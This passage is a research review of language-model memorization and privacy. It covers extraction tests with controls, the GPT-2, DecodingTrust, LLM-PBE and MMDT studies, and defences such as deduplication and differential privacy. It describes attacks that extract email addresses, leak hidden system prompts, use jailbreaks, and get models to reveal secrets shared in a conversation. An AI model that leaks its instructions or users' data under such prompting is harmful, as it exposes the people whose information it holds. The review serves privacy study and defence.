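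Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) give a more general answer in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*. They run the same procedure on training text and on controls, which are similar texts that the model cannot have seen. Any success on the controls must come from something other than memorization. They asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open model with public training data, to repeat 3,000 passages of each kind. It repeated 70.1% of the training passages and 70.6% of the controls, so repeating a passage on request is not evidence of memorization.

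They then tested the base version of the model on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after training ended. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it continued the passage exactly.

| Length of the exact match | Training passages | Unseen passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.8% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.02% |

About 24% of the apparent 10-token extractions (1.8 divided by 7.54) are false positives, meaning that ordinary predictability could account for them. The comparison does not show which ones. At 50 tokens, false positives nearly disappear, and the single match among the unseen passages contained older text.

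When the model's probabilities are available, the test can also judge a single passage. It ranks the passage's probability among those of $N$ controls and computes

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls that score at least as high}}{N + 1}$$

With 5,000 controls and a permitted false-positive rate of 0.1%, a passage counts as memorized only if it scores higher than the fifth-highest control.

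This is close to exposure, which also depends on a rank divided by the number of items ranked. An exposure of 10 bits corresponds to a $\hat{p}$ of about 0.001. Cooper and colleagues do not discuss exposure, and they cite *The Secret Sharer* only in passing, as one of several other ways to study memorization.

The canary test has better controls, because the tester picks the canary at random from the strings it is ranked against. The newer test uses natural text, so its controls match only approximately, and 12 of the 5,000 Wikipedia controls turned out to contain text from before the cutoff. But it needs no planted data, so an outsider can use it on a finished model. The GPT-2 attack also needs no planted data, but its false-positive rate is unknown. Comparing GPT-2's score for a sample with a score from a smaller model or zlib removes many predictable texts, but doesn't show how many remain.

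#### Which GPT-2 findings hold up?

Cooper and colleagues did not rerun the GPT-2 study, but their reasoning suggests which of its results are reliable evidence of memorization. The strongest evidence is the long random strings. The GPT-2 team found 21 number sequences that they estimated had at least 50 bits of randomness. At 50 bits, 600,000 random guesses would have about a one in two billion chance of hitting a given string. A suitable control would be another random string in the same format, and no model could be expected to produce one it had never seen. The Reddit links and the full sets of contact details are nearly as reliable, since a model could not produce a random code or a stranger's phone number just by predicting likely text.

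The evidence is weaker for predictable text. The 604 examples include runs of consecutive integers, square numbers and Fibonacci numbers, which a model might continue correctly without having memorized any particular page. OpenAI's check confirmed that the text was in the training data, but not that this was why the model produced it. The team also set no minimum length for a match, so some of the shorter ones may be coincidences. But the 24% figure does not apply to GPT-2, because OLMo 2 32B is about 20 times larger and probably better at predicting unseen text, and the two studies counted matches differently.

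Cooper and colleagues also distinguish memorization from extraction. By their test, Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But some of those passages were so improbable that sampling one would take far longer than the age of the universe. Only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. They therefore call text extractably memorized only if it passes the comparison with controls and a realistic number of attempts would very probably produce it. The GPT-2 examples did appear within a realistic number of attempts, but a single appearance does not show that they would reliably appear again.

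### Reducing the risk

Carlini and colleagues advised developers to remove duplicate documents and text repeated within a document, and to limit how much any one source contributes. They also advised choosing sources carefully, because many of the sensitive examples came from sites known to host such material. Pastebin, where people post text anonymously, was the 12th most common site in GPT-2's training data. Filters help remove personal information but will always miss some, so the team recommended testing the finished model for memorization, even after differentially private training.

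Differential privacy fits web text badly because it protects one record at a time. If each webpage is a record, the guarantee covers a string that occurs 300 times on one page, but it weakens when the same information appears on several pages. With $\varepsilon = 1$, and ignoring $\delta$, including one page can change the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most $e$, or about 2.72. For the person whose details appeared on six pages, that limit grows to $e^6$, or about 403, and a book copied onto thousands of pages has practically no protection.

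A developer could treat all the pages about one person as a single record, but would first have to find those pages, and many pages mention several people. Wallace and colleagues concluded that training on the open web might be "a fundamentally flawed approach" and argued for spending more on carefully chosen training data.

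## What has the Berkeley group found since, and how much does memorization matter now?

After the GPT-2 study, Song's work on memorization moved from single attacks to test suites that compare many models. She co-wrote three of these between 2023 and 2025, and then a survey of the field. Newer models have replaced the ones she tested, so the scores are outdated, but the comparisons still help explain why some models leak more than others.

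"The Berkeley group" fits some of these papers better than others. DecodingTrust's lead authors were all at the University of Illinois. LLM-PBE has thirteen authors, six of them at Berkeley, and its acknowledgements name RDI as a funder. MMDT's acknowledgements don't name RDI as a funder, and neither DecodingTrust nor the survey lists it as an affiliation, so Song is the main link between the center and the three papers other than LLM-PBE.

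### Email addresses in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight aspects of trustworthiness, including privacy. OpenAI had not disclosed the training data, but the team guessed that it included the Enron emails because the Pile, a widely used public collection of training text, contains them. They tried to recover about 3,300 email addresses, leaving out Enron's own, which follow a predictable first-name-dot-last-name pattern.

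In one test, they gave the models up to 200 tokens of the text before an address in the original email. GPT-3.5 completed at most 5.23% of the addresses correctly and GPT-4 at most 3.97%. GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters that did train on the Pile, had reached 8.80% in earlier research.

In another test, the prompt contained only the person's name and up to five other people's names and email addresses as examples. When the examples shared the target's email domain (the part after the @), GPT-4 got up to 48.19% right. When the examples had different domains, neither model got more than 0.52%.

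Much of the 48% that the team treats as leaked training data could be guesswork. If the examples show that Jane Smith's colleagues have addresses like "jdoe", a model can guess "jsmith" without having memorized it. The team did not test any people whose addresses were certain to be absent from the training data, so the results cannot distinguish guessing from memorization. Even when the examples came from other domains, GPT-4 got the part before the @ right up to 22% of the time. The smaller percentages from the emails' own text are better evidence of memorization.

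Wang and colleagues also tested for leaks unrelated to training data, in which a model reveals secrets that a user shared during the conversation. When instructed to protect personal information, GPT-4 protected all 18 kinds in the test. Given three examples of an assistant revealing such information, both models leaked every kind. GPT-4 also sometimes revealed news it had been told "confidentially" but not news it had been told "in confidence".

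### Why larger models leaked more and newer ones less

In *LLM-PBE*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2024) built a toolkit that covers extraction, membership inference, jailbreaks and prompt leaking. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. Prompt leaking makes a model reveal the hidden instructions its operator gave it.

To isolate the effect of model size, the team tested Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same text, including the Enron emails, in the same order. The larger models returned more of the addresses, and extraction rose faster with size than scores on a set of easy science questions did. As a control, the team repeated the attack on made-up emails that no model had seen. Accuracy was zero in most cases, so the models were not working out full addresses from context. This also makes it more likely that the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 results from the emails'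 text reflected memorization.

The effect of model size can be modest. Among the chat versions of Meta's Llama 2, the extraction rate was 3.54% with 7 billion parameters and 4.59% with 70 billion, an increase of about 30% for a model ten times as large.

*The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey that Song co-wrote, wrongly credits the 2021 GPT-2 paper with showing that memorization grows log-linearly with model size, meaning that each tenfold increase in parameters adds roughly the same amount of memorization. The GPT-2 paper compared only three model sizes on one page of links, and Carlini has since written that it had just "a tiny bit of evidence" on the question.

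The law comes from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Carlini and others that measured the trend in GPT-Neo models. The paper used GPT-2 models as a baseline because they were trained on different text, according to the course slides *Lecture 22*. The GPT-2 scores did not grow with model size, so better guessing alone cannot explain the trend.

Li and colleagues also found that newer models seemed to leak less. They attacked the March, June and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, and the leakage fell with each update, though by less with the second. The November version returned 3.39% of the Enron addresses, and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 returned 0.42%.

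The two findings are compatible because the comparisons differ. The Pythia models differ only in size, while the GPT-3.5 versions may differ in training data, safety training and size. OpenAI did not disclose what it changed between versions, and Claude 2.1 came from another company.

An extraction test also counts only what a model outputs, so a model that refuses to answer scores the same as one that hasn't memorized the text. Wang and colleagues saw GPT-4 reply that it lacked enough information, and suggested this was one reason it scored below GPT-Neo. Nasr and colleagues, including Eric Wallace, found in 2023 that safety training had hidden memorized text in ChatGPT without removing it. The falling GPT-3.5 scores therefore show that an ordinary user was less likely to see an address, but not that the later versions had memorized fewer addresses.

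Pythia models of a given size also returned more addresses after they had trained on more text. A newer model could therefore be smaller than its predecessor and still memorize more.

Jailbreaks did not help with extraction. Adding one to the prompt left the extraction rate for the largest Llama 2 model at about 4.5%. Removing the instruction to continue the text raised the rate from 4.65% to 5.32%. Most jailbreaks are designed to get past a model's refusal of dangerous requests, and the opening of an old email does not look like a dangerous request.

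The effect of size also depends on the attack. Larger Llama 2 models were harder to jailbreak, with attack success rates falling from 72.4% to 58.9% for prompts written by another model. But they leaked their hidden instructions more easily, probably because they were also better at following an attacker's instructions.

GPT-4 leaked 80.7% of its hidden prompts by the loosest measure, a similarity score above 90 out of 100. That threshold is too low, because randomly shuffling a text still gives an average score of 83.9. With a threshold of 99.9, GPT-4 leaked 38%, and the best of five defensive instructions reduced this only to 34%.

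### From text to images

In *MMDT*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of testing to models that generate or interpret images. They took about 1,000 captioned, people-related pictures from LAION, a public dataset that many image generators train on. They gave the captions to eight generators and compared the generated images with the originals.

The team found no clear pixel-for-pixel copying, but the generators did reproduce particular celebrities, paintings, arrangements of objects and even the "Getty Images" watermark. The team calls this concept-level memorization. The watermark is the most convincing example, since a caption is unlikely to ask for one. The similarity scores, which ranged from 0.63 to 0.78 with 1 as a perfect match, are harder to interpret because any generator that follows a caption naming a celebrity will produce something similar to the original. The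 team also reported no comparison scores for pictures from outside the training data.

The other privacy tests measured inference. The team collected 1,816 Google Street View images from after 2023, avoiding landmarks, and asked models to locate them. OpenAI's GPT-4o named the right country for 98% of the images, the right city for 60% and the right ZIP code for 27%. Only GPT-4V ever refused, in at most 1.61% of cases. Many of the models had finished training before these images existed, so they were probably combining general knowledge with visual clues.

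### Which defences work on large models?

Strong evidence supports deduplication. Xiong and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which models trained on data with duplicates produced ten times as many memorized tokens as models trained on deduplicated data. Another 2022 study, by Nikhil Kandpal, Wallace and Colin Raffel, found that the effect of repetition is more than proportional, so models reproduce a passage that occurs ten times in the training data more than ten times as often as one that occurs once. Removing copies therefore helps a great deal, and models seldom reproduce passages that occur rarely. But deduplication does little to protect a small private dataset that a developer trains on for several epochs.

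Li and colleagues tested this situation by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 for four epochs on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They compared two defences: scrubbing, which removes names and other personal details from the text before training, and differential privacy with ε = 8. The membership inference column gives the chance that the attack ranks a random training case above a random unseen one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

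| Defence | Perplexity on unseen cases | Membership inference | Details extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.53 | 97.9% | 24.2% |
| Scrubbing | 14.01 | 87.0% | 4.0% |
| Differential privacy | 8.02 | 50.9% | 3.2% |

Differential privacy gave the best protection and raised perplexity by only about 7%, while scrubbing nearly doubled it. An ε of 8 is a weak guarantee, since it allows one training record to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of nearly 3,000. But as in the 2019 experiments, the measured protection was much better than the guarantee.

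The cost was low partly because the team used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Fine-tuning with differential privacy protects only the fine-tuning data. Li and colleagues considered it infeasible to retrain a large model from scratch with differential privacy, and Xiong and colleagues report that its use on large models remains limited because it requires a lot of computation and reduces accuracy.

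Newer versions of the method can protect everything one user contributed, rather than one record at a time. In a 2024 study that Xiong and colleagues describe, this user-level protection made canaries much harder to extract. User-level protection suits data with known owners, such as company emails, better than web text.

Other defences apply after training. Machine unlearning adjusts a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. It can take less than 1/100,000 of the computation that retraining would, but it does not guarantee that the data is gone. A 2025 method called ParaPO trains the model to prefer a summary of a memorized passage over the passage itself. It reduced unwanted copying and preserved deliberate quotation, but slightly weakened the model's mathematics and reasoning.

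Activation steering changes the model's internal signals while it generates text, pushing it away from patterns linked to memorized passages. One study reduced memorization by up to 60% this way with little loss of performance. The memorized text remains in the weights, however, so anyone who can download the model can run it without the steering.

Researchers have also tried to find where a memorized passage is stored and delete it. In one test, removing fewer than 0.5% of a model's neurons cut its recall of the targeted passage by 60%. But the neurons that store one passage often help store others, so deleting them can damage memories the developer wants to keep.

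### Memorization in diffusion language models

Most language models generate text from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with blanks and fills in some of them at each step, in no fixed order. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that the number of steps affects how much memorized text the model outputs.

This is because when the model fills in several tokens in one step, it chooses each independently of the others. Suppose two blanks stand for the memorized digits 28, and the model gives each correct digit a probability of 0.5 while both are blank. Filling both at once recovers the number with probability 0.25. If the model fills in the 2 first, and this raises the probability of the 8 to 0.9, the probability of recovering the number is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

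Luo and colleagues proved that, when a model fills in tokens in a fixed order, splitting its steps into smaller ones never lowers the chance of recovering a text exactly. The proof assumes that additional correct context never makes the remaining tokens less likely. In one of their examples, LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, recovered an email address over many steps but got it wrong in a single step. An audit that uses few steps can therefore underestimate what the same model would reveal with more.

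When given the same opening text, the diffusion models leaked substantially less personal information than the left-to-right ones. This suggests that leakage depends on how a model is trained and how it generates text, as well as on its size and data.

Left-to-right models still dominate, and they still memorize training data. Luo and colleagues describe work by Ahmed and colleagues, who extracted large parts of copyrighted books almost word for word from deployed commercial systems, though some of the attacks needed jailbreaks. This is further evidence that the falling scores of 2023 don't mean newer models memorize less.

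### Does memorization get too much attention?

Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers have concentrated on memorization while more pressing privacy harms lie elsewhere. They distinguish five kinds of incident:

- A model repeats its training data.
- A provider exposes users' chats, or uses them in ways that users did not knowingly accept.
- An AI agent leaks information from the files and accounts it works with.
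- A model infers someone's age, location or other attributes from harmless-looking text or photos.
- A model gathers scattered public facts about one person.

They reviewed 1,322 papers on AI privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. Of these, 92% dealt with the first two kinds of incident and less than 8% with the other three combined. The 92% includes research on protecting chats with cryptography as well as research on memorization.

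Their examples include privacy harms that don't involve memorization. ChatGPT's research tool found the name of a person's cat in a comment hidden in a webpage's code, and pet names are common answers to password-recovery questions. More than 370,000 conversations with the chatbot Grok became public through shared links. A count of papers shows which harms researchers have studied most, but ranking the harms would also require data on how often each one occurs and how serious it is.

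Results from Song's own papers support part of the objection. Claude 2.1 revealed hardly any Enron addresses, but Li and colleagues also asked Claude models to infer attributes such as age and occupation from comments that did not state them. Claude 2.1 was right 35.4% of the time, and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 87.1% of the time. The comments were artificial and the models had three guesses, so real-world rates may differ. But the risk from such inferences grew as the models became more capable, and deduplicating the training data would not reduce it. The risk from location guessing would presumably grow with capability too.

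Song has continued to stress memorization. In 2025 she gave several talks on AI safety and security, including *Towards Building Safe and Secure AI*, an invited talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR. According to one listener's summary of these talks, she said that models may memorize much more than researchers can currently measure, and that this matters even more for AI agents and systems that keep learning. Her concerns also extend beyond memorization, and notes on her December 2025 lecture, *Lecture 12*, list a broad range of risks, including privacy, copyright, scams and loss of control.

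The survey offers some support for the claim about measurement. In one study it cites, random sampling nearly doubled the risk of leakage compared with always choosing the most likely token, so a test that uses only the most likely token can miss a lot of leakage. Membership inference also cannot reliably show whether a model was trained on a particular document, because nobody can retrain a large model without that document to compare the two.

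However, the survey understates what an outsider can do. It describes the 2021 attack as prompting GPT-2 with pieces of its own training data, but the prompts came from a separate collection of web text. It then concludes that all but one of the detection methods it covers rely on someone who knows, infers or has planted the training data, although the GPT-2 attack is a second exception.

Even if models memorize more than tests reveal, the harm may not grow in proportion, because models would almost never output some of the text they have memorized, such as much of *The Da Vinci Code* in Llama 3.1 70B.

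The argument about continual learning is stronger. Xiong and colleagues report that models tend to forget data from early in training and retain data from late in training. A system that keeps training on its users' conversations would therefore be most likely to retain the newest ones.

The two sides largely agree that memorization matters more when companies train on private conversations than when they train only on public webpages. Mireshghallah and Li criticize Anthropic's September 2025 decision to train on consumer chats unless users opt out, and they count chats among the data that a model can later repeat.

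The risk also depends on which stage of training uses the chats. Aneesh Pappu, one of the survey's authors, led a 2024 study of code generation. Most of what a model memorized during fine-tuning survived later reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the model learns from people's ratings of its answers. The researchers found little sign that the model memorized the data used in the reinforcement learning itself.
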